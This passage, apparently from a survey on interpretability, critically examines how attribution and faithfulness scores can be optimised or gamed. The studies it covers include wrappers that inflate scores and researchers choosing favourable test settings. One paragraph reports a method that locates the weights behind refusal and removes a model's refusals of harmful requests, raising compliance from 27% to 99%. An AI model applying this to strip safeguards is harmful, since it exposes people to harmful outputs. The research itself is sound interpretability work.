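Their planted-word test does use other evidence. They gave each sentence a random new label, so that its original words no longer predicted the label, and then planted text that did. The short version added one word at the start or end, such as "terrible" for one label and "excellent" for the other, and the long version added a whole sentence. The replacement version changed common words according to the label, for example turning "a", "an" and "the" all into "a" for one label and into "the" for the other. Each version had a symmetric form, with planted text for both labels, and an asymmetric form, with planted text for only one. A model trained on such data can beat guessing only by using the planted text.

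The table shows averages over the six versions, next to the scores on the ordinary sentiment model. If the experimenters planted k words, "Found" is the share of them that appear among the explanation's k top-ranked words. "Depth" is the rank of the lowest-ranked planted word divided by the text's length, so lower is better. The plain gradient ranks words by how much the output changes when their embeddings change slightly.

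| Explanation | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Found | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched ranking | 0.720 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

The searched rankings score 0.071 higher than LIME but find the same share of planted words. The plain gradient scores far lower than any other real method but has the best depth.

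The searched rankings did best on asymmetric long additions, finding 92% of the planted words to LIME's 84%. On symmetric long additions they found 67%, behind LIME and occlusion (72% each) and the plain gradient (70%). On symmetric replacements they found 60%, behind SHAP (65%) and LIME (63%). Zhou and Shah attribute this to how well the score matches the model's rule. In the asymmetric case, deleting the planted sentence produces a normal example of the other label, so deletion tests exactly what the model learned. In the symmetric case, deletion leaves a text with no planted sentence, which never occurred in training. The test is also somewhat harsh on long additions, because a model may need only one telling word of a planted sentence, and an explanation that names just that word scores lower for omitting the rest.

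Only the planted-word test uses information that the explanation method can't obtain, because only the experimenters know which words they planted. Zhou and Shah compare it with measuring a classifier's accuracy, where the classifier never sees the correct labels. Comprehensiveness has no hidden labels, so an explanation method can compute its own score in advance and maximise it. The drawback of planted tests is that they cover only the kinds of reasons that people can plant.

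Zhou and Shah also observe that, for any explanation method, anyone can design a score on which it ranks first by measuring how close explanations are to that method's output. Ranking first is therefore weak evidence that a method is good unless there is an independent reason to trust the score.

They conclude that their findings "largely dispel every concern" about Goodhart's law, but their tables support a narrower claim. On a sentiment model and short sentences, searching for the highest score did no visible damage, and the result was about as good as LIME. However, the additional 0.071 in score did not improve performance on the only test with hidden answers. Someone who tunes LIME on this score should not expect the last few hundredths of the score to make the explanations any better.

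### Changing the model instead of the explanation

The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built to recognise shortened texts raised the same scores much further. Its first part is a detector, a second BERT model that classifies incoming texts. For a task with two labels, the detector has five classes: one for ordinary texts, two for the top-ranked words of a text (one per label), and two for the remaining words (one per label). To train it, they split off the top 10% of tokens in each training text, as ranked by the explanation method, and assigned the whole text and both parts to their classes.

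The wrapper passes ordinary texts to the original classifier. When the detector recognises top-ranked words, the wrapper reports a confidence of 1 in the matching label. When it recognises a remainder, the wrapper reports 0. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is $p(r)-p(x\setminus r)$ for a single cut-off, so it can never exceed 1, and a perfect detector would reach exactly 1. On film reviews, the results were:

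| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Minus sufficiency, original | Minus sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The classifier's accuracy measure stayed at 92.4 throughout. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the detector for LIME was right 99.8% of the time and the combined score rose from 0.16 to 1.00. The published figures for random explanations are identical on the two datasets, so one dataset's figures may be a copying error.

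Random explanations are chosen without using the model, yet they scored higher on the wrapped model than any real explanation did on the original classifier. Of the three real methods, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness before wrapping and the lowest after. Each method had its own detector, though, so the scores after wrapping come from three different models.

A tuning program can't do any of this, because it changes only the explanation method's settings, not the model. The experiment therefore shows that comprehensiveness depends on how a model treats shortened texts, not that tuning inflates scores. Two models can agree on every ordinary text, have the same explanations and still differ by 0.7 in comprehensiveness. If someone carries occlusion settings from one model to another and the score rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the settings do not necessarily suit the second model better. That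 model may simply lose confidence more easily when words are missing. A fair comparison tests different configurations on the same model.

Hsia and colleagues also attacked a score called EVAL-X, this time by changing the explanation and not the model, as someone tuning an explanation method would. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator trained to predict the correct label from texts with random gaps. An explanation scores well if the evaluator can predict the label from the highlighted words alone. Its designers wanted to catch explanations that merely encode the prediction, for example by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative".

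The attack takes the model's prediction and highlights the words in the text that are most typical of that label in the training data, without examining how the model reached its decision. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time with ten highlighted words and 92.4% with a hundred, almost the same as the model's own 92.5%. A search over many explanation methods could unintentionally produce something similar by favouring methods that pick out words typical of the label, whether or not the model used them.

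### When larger attributions score higher

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking of the attributions, but Soft-NC and Soft-NS also use their size. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) study input attributions for language models that generate text and show that a method can therefore score higher by assigning larger numbers. In the version of the scores they use, a random mask either keeps a token's whole embedding or sets all of it to zero. The attribution $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is still the probability of keeping the token for Soft-NS and of removing it for Soft-NC.

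The scores compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after masking. Let $D_0$ be the distance between the two sets of probabilities when every embedding is zero, $D_{\text{keep}}$ the distance under the Soft-NS mask and $D_{\text{remove}}$ the distance under the Soft-NC mask. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}.$$

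An explanation that gives every token an attribution of 1 does not distinguish between tokens, yet it scores 1 on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Soft-NS keeps the whole text, so the distance is zero, and Soft-NC removes the whole text, so the distance is $D_0$.

A simplified model shows how much of the score comes from size. Suppose the loss of token $i$ always adds the same share $w_i$ of the total distance $D_0$, and the shares of all $m$ tokens add up to 1. The expected value of both scores is then $\sum_i s_i w_i$, which splits into two parts:

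$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i w_i=\bar s+\sum_{i=1}^{m}(s_i-\bar s)\Bigl(w_i-\frac1m\Bigr).$$

The first part, $\bar s$, is the average attribution. Only the second part depends on whether the larger attributions belong to the more important tokens. Doubling every attribution doubles the score, as long as none exceeds 1, even though the ranking stays the same. For example, suppose one token out of ten accounts for half the total distance. An explanation that gives this token 0.9 and the others 0 scores 0.45. Random attributions spread evenly between 0 and 1 score 0.5 on average. Real models are not additive like this, but removing more tokens will usually change their output more.

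Huang and Chan found this pattern on IMDb film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table also includes Value Zeroing, a method that removes a token's contribution inside the model, and their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. The last column uses their corrected score.

| Explanation | Expected tokens kept | Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
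| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

On the original score, random attributions came second of eight methods. On the corrected score they came last.

The correction makes every explanation keep the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the tokens. It replaces each $s_i$ with $s_i^{\alpha}$ and chooses $\alpha$ so that

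$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi .$$

Huang and Chan find the exponent $\alpha$ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For example, attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5. Raising them to the power of about 2.74 gives 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002, which brings the average down to a target of 0.3. Huang and Chan repeat this for target averages $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

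This fixes the average, but the scale of the attributions still matters. If a user halves the three attributions to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, the same target requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.84 and gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.08. The ranking and the average do not change, but the mask values are less spread out, so the corrected score will usually differ too. Anyone who tunes on this score also has to fix how the attributions are scaled between 0 and 1.

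The correction also does not always put random attributions last. With Llama, they beat attention, Value Zeroing and one other method on the corrected Soft-NC, averaged over five datasets. Grad-ELLM came first with 0.919, ahead of 0.887 for the runner-up, but this lead comes entirely from BoolQ, where scores vary widely, from 1.56 to 2.40. Soft-NC can exceed 1 when a damaged text shifts the model's output further than an all-zero input does. Scores on the other datasets stay below 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and comes fourth, behind Value Zeroing and attention at 0.57.

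Huang and Chan also tuned their own method on the corrected score. Grad-ELLM can combine information from 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers of the model, and for each dataset and model they picked the number that scored best under the same protocol as the main comparison. Most of the rival methods ran with default settings. With about 2,000 reviews per sentiment dataset, chance variation in the sample contributes little to the best of the five scores, but the tuning still gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods run with default settings.

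### Training the attributions on the objective

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in optimising an objective directly. It attributes a language model's output to its internal components instead of to words, in order to find a circuit, a small subset of components that can carry out a task. The components are either nodes, such as attention heads, or edges, the connections between nodes.

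The method gives each component a score, starting at zero, and learns the scores from pairs of similar inputs with different answers, such as two sums. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep, and a random pair of inputs.
2. Turn the scores $s_i$ into a mask $\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the program chooses $c_k$ so that the mask adds up to $k$.
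3. Run the model on the first input, but mix the output of each component: a share $\alpha_i$ of its normal value and a share $1-\alpha_i$ of its value for the second input.
4. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the first input's answer, and adjust all the scores slightly in the direction that strengthens this preference.

With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every component's mask value grows with the budget, so smaller circuits fit inside larger ones, and a single training run produces a ranking for all sizes. Earlier methods that learn masks train for one size at a time and need an additional penalty to keep the circuit small.

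The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits in four language models on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It keeps the top $k$ components, replaces the others with their values for the second input, and measures the preference $M(k)$ for the correct answer as the difference between the model's raw outputs for the two answers. With $n$ components in total, the circuit's faithfulness is

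$$F(k)=\frac{M(k)-M(0)}{M(n)-M(0)}.$$

$F$ equals 0 if the circuit achieves nothing and 1 if it favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark's score, CPR, is the area under $F$ as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the components. On the benchmark's secret test set, the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

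A circuit that matched the full model's preference at every size would score only about 1. The first of two flaws that Arora and colleagues identify is that the preference has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can make up for poor ones at others. A circuit reaches these high values by keeping components that favour the correct answer and replacing those that oppose it. A score of 5.6 therefore comes from circuits whose preference is several times stronger than the full model's, which is hard to reconcile with faithfulness in the sense of reflecting what the model does.

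The second flaw is that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits. Sizes from 50% to 100% make up half the range over which the area is computed. A random ranking whose faithfulness rises linearly from 0 to 1 over those sizes scores 0.25 there, because its circuit ends up containing every component. Circuits with less than a tenth of the components, the interesting ones, cover less than a tenth of the range.

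To address both flaws, Arora and colleagues introduced a second measure, compactness. It counts how often the circuit still prefers the correct answer, however narrowly, so it can't exceed 1. It averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives the step from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the step from 10% to 100%. On the validation data, the edge versions averaged:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
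|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| Matryoshka, all budgets equally likely | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka, small budgets more likely | 6.29 | 0.92 |
| Matryoshka, small budgets more likely, simpler optimiser | 5.89 | 0.94 |

Of these four configurations, the one with the highest CPR has the lowest compactness. A user tuning on CPR would therefore draw all budgets equally often, while one tuning on compactness would favour small budgets. The paper describes Matryoshka as ahead of integrated gradients on compactness or close behind. That is generous for edges with the standard configuration, where Matryoshka is 0.10 behind.

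The node versions allow a cleaner comparison, because Arora and colleagues also ran the method with learning switched off. Learning raised CPR, whose underlying quantity the method was optimising, from 1.33 to 2.06, but raised compactness only from 0.47 to 0.48.

Overfitting to the validation examples does not explain this. Arora and colleagues tuned the learning rate on validation data, and the node version averaged 2.06 on both that data and the public test data. Results for single tasks were noisier. On one set of difficult science questions, the reported run scored 2.99, while three runs with different random seeds averaged 2.50.

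Arora and colleagues also tested rankings beyond the training objective, by measuring how much performance a ranking learned on one task recovered on another. They did this for all pairs of tasks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Rankings carried over well between subtraction, addition and calculating with months, and the same two attention heads, which earlier work had also linked to arithmetic, ranked high on all three. Transfer was better where the attributions of the two tasks correlated more strongly. So the method found some machinery that the tasks share and did not only fit the prompts of one task. All of these comparisons were made within a single model, so they don't show whether settings or rankings transfer to a different one.

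Another experiment measured outcomes that were not used in training. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, starting from a base model that does not refuse. Arora and colleagues trained attributions to find the weights responsible for refusal, using a judge model's ratings of the answers as the objective. Resetting the top 1% of weights in Llama 3.1 8B to their base-model values raised compliance on a separate set of harmful requests from 27% to 99%. The school mathematics score fell from 81.0 to 79.5, and the instruction-following score from 74.7 to 71.7. Resetting the 1% of weights chosen by expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, also removed most refusals, but the instruction-following score fell to 47.5. In this experiment, the directly optimised attributions were clearly better at preserving abilities outside the training objective.

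### Why optimisation helped in some cases and misled in others

Zhou and Shah's mild result and Hsia and colleagues' drastic one concern the same two scores. On Zhou and Shah's ordinary sentiment model, random rankings scored 0.006 and the best search scored 0.720. For most of the methods in between, a higher score went with finding more planted words. In Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, random explanations reached 0.77. Tuning resembles the first case because the model stays fixed, but the second becomes relevant when someone who wants a good score also controls the model.

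An optimiser can still take shortcuts when the model is fixed. The search by Zhou and Shah had little room for them because its score has an upper limit and depends only on how the words are ranked. Soft-NC and Soft-NS also depend on the size of the attributions, and CPR has no upper limit. With any of these three scores, an optimiser can gain a great deal without identifying the important parts any better.

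A user can check for such shortcuts before tuning, with little extra work. Multiplying all the attributions by a constant should leave the score unchanged. Random attributions should score near the bottom, and a circuit that behaves exactly like the full model should get the highest possible score. Soft-NS fails the first two checks and CPR fails the third. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency passed the first two on the sentiment model, but the search found no additional planted words when it gained the final 0.071 over LIME. Small differences between high scores therefore need to be confirmed with a measure that the tuning did not use.

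## Studies that tune explanation methods by their scores

Ordinary tuning changes only the settings of an explanation method, so it rarely produces anything as extreme as a random explanation with a high score. A more common weakness is that other weights, another score or another search procedure would have selected different settings. Several published studies report enough numbers to check this.

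### AutoXAI and the weights behind its ranking

AutoXAI, which Cugny and colleagues built in 2022, was an early attempt to automate the whole choice. The user states what needs explaining and in what form, and the program selects the explanation methods and quality measures that fit. It then tunes each method by maximising

$$A=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c}w_q\,\mathrm{sc}_q(m_q),$$

where $m_q$ is the raw score on measure $q$, $w_q$ is the weight the user gives it and $c$ is the number of measures. Maximising $A$ is the same as minimising a loss of $-A$. The function $\mathrm{sc}_q$ puts the measures on a common scale, based on the results so far. At the start there are no results, so AutoXAI first runs every method with its default settings.

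Cugny and colleagues tried the program on tables of numbers. In their main example, a small neural network predicts how diabetes will progress in 442 patients, from ten measurements each. AutoXAI tuned LIME and Kernel SHAP on three measures. Robustness is high if similar patients get similar explanations. Fidelity is high if the attributions correctly predict how the output changes when noise is added to the inputs. Brevity is high if the explanation names few measurements. The weights were 1, 2 and 0.5. These are the rescaled scores of three LIME configurations from the published ranking:

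| Measurements named | Samples | Robustness | Fidelity | Brevity | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,656 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 8,782 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| 5 | 5,392 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |

The shortest explanation ranks first, although it has the lowest fidelity of the three. The number of measurements named is both a setting of LIME and one of the scores, so the program can raise the brevity score by naming fewer measurements, whatever the model does. The ranking also depends on the weight given to brevity, which was 0.5. The explanation with five measurements would have come first at weights below 0.22, and the one with three at weights between 0.22 and 0.48, though a user is unlikely to have a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.48.

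On a second diabetes dataset, with a network that classifies patients, LIME's fidelity moved in the opposite direction, falling from 1.435 with one measurement to −0.481 with five. The best explanation length therefore differed even between two medical datasets with similar networks.

Cugny and colleagues noticed that brevity conflicts with the other measures. They advise users to look at explanations of several lengths before choosing, and warn that a short explanation can hide a bias in the model. Treating AutoXAI's ranking as a shortlist in this way is more defensible than automatically taking the top entry.

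The program also shows a trade-off between speed and noise. Cugny and colleagues cut the time needed to compute the robustness of LIME from 488 seconds to 1.2 seconds by stopping the calculation early and reusing earlier results. The average score changed little, from −70.7 to −67.6, but its standard deviation rose from 0.64 to 3.12. The standard deviation of infidelity, the raw measure behind the fidelity score, rose tenfold. Such shortcuts let a user try more configurations and make each score noisier, and both effects inflate the score of the configuration that ranks first.

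### o-MEGA: eleven methods for matching texts

In 2025, Kriš and colleagues adapted the idea to language models with their tool o-MEGA, using fact-checking as a case study. A language model turns a social media post and a list of already checked claims into embeddings, then picks the claim whose embedding is most similar to the post's. For example, it should match a post about newly released Pfizer documents with the claim that these documents show the company's vaccine is 12% effective. The explanation has to show which words made the two texts similar.

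Five annotators marked the words that justified each match. Kriš and colleagues discarded the pairs without a majority verdict, which left 512. They measured faithfulness with the AOPC versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and plausibility by agreement with the annotators' markings. The ranking uses the plain average of the two. Seven of the eleven methods are enough to show the pattern:

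| Method | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, by token | 0.675 | 0.963 | 0.819 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.627 | 0.967 | 0.797 |
| Saliency | 0.621 | 0.966 | 0.794 |
| LIME | 0.599 | 0.962 | 0.781 |
| Occlusion, by word | 0.605 | 0.946 | 0.776 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.563 | 0.952 | 0.757 |
| LRP | 0.354 | 0.927 | 0.641 |

Saliency is the plain gradient, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Across all eleven methods, faithfulness ranges from 0.927 to 0.967, while plausibility, which measures agreement with people, ranges from 0.354 to 0.675, a range eight times as wide. Differences in the average therefore come mostly from plausibility. Sorting the methods by plausibility alone gives the same order as sorting by the average, except that word-level occlusion comes fifth instead of seventh.

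Kriš and colleagues recommend occlusion for this task. On faithfulness alone, Gradient SHAP comes first and occlusion third, but the leading methods differ by only a few thousandths. Gradient SHAP would overtake occlusion in the combined score only if faithfulness had more than 92% of the weight. These results give users a reason to choose occlusion if they want explanations that fact-checkers find convincing, but little basis for choosing a method if they want to know what the model relied on.

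A faithfulness of 0.96 is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't give the formula that combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one number, and the table has no row for random attributions. If random attributions scored 0.92, the range from 0.927 to 0.967 would cover most of what a method can achieve. If they scored 0.2, all eleven methods would be good and nearly equal.

The advice against LRP seems to have more support, since LRP comes last on both measures, but the methods did not have equal chances to improve through tuning. The paper lists no tuned settings for LRP and four other methods, whereas LIME's number of samples, distance measure, kernel width and linear-fit penalty could all be tuned. The choice of rules can change LRP's explanations a great deal, so its last place may apply only to the version tested.

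Some of the tuning only chose between two sample counts, 80 or 90 for LIME and Kernel SHAP and 10 or 15 for Gradient SHAP. It selected the larger count each time, as expected, since the number of samples only affects precision. Going from 80 to 90 samples reduces the random error by only about 6%.

### A winner that changes with the search

Kriš and colleagues also compared search procedures. Some maximised the aggregate score, while others treated faithfulness and plausibility as separate goals. The exhaustive search tried 35 configurations, and the others made 14 attempts each, some of which repeated earlier ones. For the searches with two goals, the last column gives the average of the published faithfulness and plausibility scores.

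| Search | Goals | Attempts | Repeats | Winner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | one | 35 | 0 | Saliency | 0.784 |
| Parzen estimator | one | 14 | 4 | Saliency | 0.784 |
| Gaussian process | one | 14 | 1 | Saliency | 0.780 |
| Exhaustive | two | 35 | 0 | Occlusion | 0.802 |
| Parzen estimator | two | 14 | 5 | Occlusion | 0.790 |
| Evolutionary (two variants) | two | 14 | 7 | Saliency | 0.782 |

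The Parzen estimator and the Gaussian process use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The evolutionary searches recombine the best configurations found so far. They tried only seven different configurations in 14 attempts, so they may never have tried the best version of occlusion.

The results of the two exhaustive searches are harder to reconcile. An exhaustive search tries every configuration, and both runs made 35 attempts, yet one found saliency to be the best method, with an average of 0.784, and the other found occlusion, with 0.802. If both had scored the same configurations on the same pairs with equal weights, the first search would have found occlusion too. The runs must therefore have differed in some way that the paper doesn't report.

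Kriš and colleagues treat occlusion as the correct answer when there are two goals, and call saliency inferior. When there is one goal, they credit the Parzen estimator with finding saliency, the same winner as the exhaustive search. The paper reports occlusion's average in three places, as 0.819, 0.802 and 0.790. These figures differ by up to 0.029, which is more than occlusion's lead of 0.022 over Gradient SHAP in the main ranking.

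The paper reports no held-out split, so the same 512 pairs were apparently used to select the winner and to compute its published score. Assuming a spread of 0.25 between examples, as in the theory section, the best of 35 equally good configurations would score about 0.02 too high if their errors were independent, and about 0.01 too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. An error of that size would not be enough to put LRP first, but it could change which of occlusion, Gradient SHAP and saliency scores highest.

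### Searching 2,592 versions of LRP

An older study of image models, *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022), shows how much LRP's settings can improve or worsen its results. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues tuned gamma, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, on the convolutional image classifier VGG-13. They divided the network into four groups, consisting of the early, middle and late convolutional layers and the final classifying layers. Each group got its own gamma, chosen from 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10, which makes $6^4=1{,}296$ combinations.

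They ran every combination on two versions of the network, for a total of 2,592. The original contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. The second merges each of these layers with a neighbouring one. Both versions give exactly the same output for every image.

Pahde and colleagues scored the explanations in five ways. They measured faithfulness by blurring the most relevant regions and computing the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Localisation measures how much of the relevance falls on the object that people marked, so it is a plausibility score. The other three scores measure how concentrated the explanation is, how stable it is under small changes to the image, and how much it changes when LRP explains a different class.

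Each score favoured a different combination of gammas. Stability depended mainly on gamma in the early layers and hardly at all on the rest. The difference between classes depended mostly on gamma in the final layers. A search that tuned on stability alone would therefore pick three of the four gammas more or less at random.

A high gamma in the early layers was the one setting that did well on faithfulness, localisation and concentration. That is better evidence than a good result on a single score, but the three scores are not fully independent. Pahde and colleagues attribute the gain to less noise in the explanations, and a less noisy map can do well on all three scores without telling people more about the model.

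The best gamma for faithfulness in the early layers also depended strongly on whether the network's normalisation layers had been merged. The merged and unmerged versions compute the same function, so tuning gamma partly compensates for how the network is implemented.

Each point on the published curves fixes gamma for one group of layers and averages over all 216 combinations of values for the other groups. The curves therefore show the typical effect of each gamma value, and combining the best value for each group may not give the best overall setting.

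### A finer grid helps one score and hurts another

Sometimes two scores disagree for a reason that is easy to trace. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) introduced an image attribution method that divides the picture into a grid and blacks out random cells. A cell's attribution is the strength of the statistical dependence between whether it is visible and the model's output. The main setting is the number of cells along each side of the grid.

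Two common scores for image explanations correspond roughly to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Deletion blacks out the most important parts first and averages the model's confidence along the way, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a black image and adds the most important parts first, so higher is better. Novello and colleagues tried several grid sizes on 1,000 images with the classifier MobileNetV2, and averaged over 27 runs:

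| Cells per side | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.097 | 0.402 |
| 9 | 0.092 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.340 |

A finer grid improves the deletion score by 7% and worsens the insertion score by 15%. Novello and colleagues explain that a fine grid produces a sharp map, which picks out the small regions whose removal lowers the model's output score most. A coarse grid spreads the importance over a larger area, so when insertion rebuilds the image from black, it restores useful surroundings along with the object.

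Tuning on deletion would lead a user to choose ten cells, while tuning on insertion would lead them to choose six. Insertion minus deletion is also better at six cells (0.305) than at ten (0.250), because insertion varies more. More images would not resolve the conflict, since both trends are real properties of the scores.

Novello and colleagues prefer deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black image very unlike the model's usual inputs. The argument is sensible, but it also suits their method, which on MobileNetV2 scores better than RISE, an older method that also hides random regions, on deletion (0.093 against 0.115) but worse on insertion (0.392 against 0.443). They ran the main comparison with seven cells per side and did not use the finer grid to widen their lead.

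The film review in the first section shows the same conflict in text. One-word occlusion scored better on comprehensiveness, while two-word occlusion scored better on sufficiency. A larger window spreads importance over neighbouring words, much as a coarse grid spreads it over neighbouring pixels.

### Choosing settings by faithfulness in a language model

The scores described so far are all computed by removing parts of the input. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) instead changed the model's internal state and checked whether its answer changed as their explanation predicted. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021.

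Their explanations describe how the model retrieves a fact. Given "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J continues with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the list of numbers that represents Miles Davis at some layer of the model. The explanation claims that a simple linear formula,

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s)=\beta W s+b,$$

turns $s$ into the representation from which the model reads off the answer, and that the same $W$ and $b$ work for other musicians. Hernandez and colleagues estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each relation. The remaining settings are the layer at which they read $s$, the scale $\beta$, and the rank, which is the number of directions they keep when they run the formula backwards.

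They used two measures. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the model give the same next token. Causality measures whether the formula can be used to change the model's answer. Running the formula backwards gives the change to $s$ that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", and the intervention succeeds if the model then answers "guitar".

If faithfulness and causality both reflect how good the formula is, they should rise and fall together across the 47 relations, such as a country's capital or an adjective's opposite. Their correlation was 0.84 when Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank that gave each relation the best causality, but 0.74 when they chose them for the best faithfulness. Tuning on faithfulness therefore made it a worse predictor of whether the intervention would work.

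They offer a partial explanation. As the layer gets deeper, interventions start to fail before faithfulness drops, because other parts of the network already contain information about Miles Davis and changing $s$ alone no longer removes it. Similarly, above a rank of about 256, causality declines while faithfulness stays level. A search by faithfulness can therefore select deep layers and high ranks at which the interventions work badly.

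The size of the gap is less certain than its cause. With 47 relations, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.73 to 0.91, which just includes 0.74. The comparison also slightly favours the first procedure, which selects layers and ranks by causality, because Hernandez and colleagues chose $\beta$ to make the two measures agree as well as possible under that procedure and then used the same $\beta$ for both correlations. At $\beta=1$ the first correlation would have been 0.58. However, values of $\beta$ close to the chosen one give almost the same correlation, so the 0.84 does not depend on one exact setting.

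### What an average hides about single explanations

All these studies choose settings by an average score over many examples, but people usually read one explanation at a time. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested how much single explanations depend on the settings. They ran seven attribution methods on 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers, changing one setting at a time.

Many explanations changed visibly. LIME produced different maps for the same photograph when only the random seed changed. To test occlusion with a square patch, Bansal and colleagues made two images of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because the model still recognised the ball with a piece missing. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. The right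 patch size depends on the object's size, which varies between images and which the user doesn't know in advance.

Changing the patch size by just one pixel left the maps looking almost identical, but the score for locating the object in a single image varied by about 10% of its average.

Bansal and colleagues state in their summary that average scores over the dataset do not reflect this sensitivity, but their detailed results support this only for some settings. Changing LIME's random seed barely moved the average insertion score, while changing the number of regions into which LIME divides the image moved it 130 times as much. For a method that searches for the smallest blur that hides the object from the model, changing the number of search steps moved the average 74 times as much as changing the seed did.

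Averaging explains the difference. A new seed raises the scores of some images and lowers those of others, more or less independently. Averaging 1,735 independent changes shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{1735}\approx 42$. If a new seed typically changes a single image's score by 0.05, the average changes by about 0.001. Changing the number of regions moves most images' scores in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove the effect.

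A stable average score is weak evidence that a single explanation can be trusted. Two LIME configurations could have the same average score even if one of them gives a different explanation for the same input on every run. A user who needs reliable single explanations has to measure this consistency separately, for example by running the chosen configuration with ten seeds and comparing the top-ranked words.

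The effect of the settings also depends on the model. Bansal and colleagues included two classifiers trained to ignore small changes to the pixels. When the settings changed, explanation quality scores varied 2.4 times less for these classifiers than for ordinary ones.

### The score has settings too

Later work examined the settings of the score rather than those of the explanation method. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) studied faithfulness tests that remove an image model's input pixels in order of importance. Anyone running such a test must decide how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with, how to turn the resulting curve into one number, and how to rescale the attributions beforehand. Published papers differ on these decisions, and reviewers accept most of the options. Even three accepted options for each of the four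 decisions would give 81 versions of the test.

On images of handwritten digits, replacing the removed pixels with blur instead of random noise changed the order of three methods. Lower scores are better here:

| Method | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first, although the model, the images and the explanations are the same. Wickstrøm and colleagues show that someone could exploit this deliberately. If $F_m(a)$ is the score of method $m$ under version $a$ of the test, and higher is better, a researcher who wants to promote method $m$ can search the accepted versions $A$ for

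$$\max_{a\in A}\Bigl[F_m(a)-\sum_{m'\neq m}F_{m'}(a)\Bigr].$$

Lower scores are better in the digit example, so the signs are reversed. For LRP, the expression is 18.98 with noise and 28.52 with blur, so someone promoting LRP would choose blur. For saliency, it is 28.90 with noise and 21.22 with blur, so someone promoting saliency would choose noise. Both could cite earlier papers to defend their choice.

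This can happen without bad intentions. A researcher who switches from noise to blur because the noise results "look wrong", and stops when the expected method ranks first, has informally run the same search.

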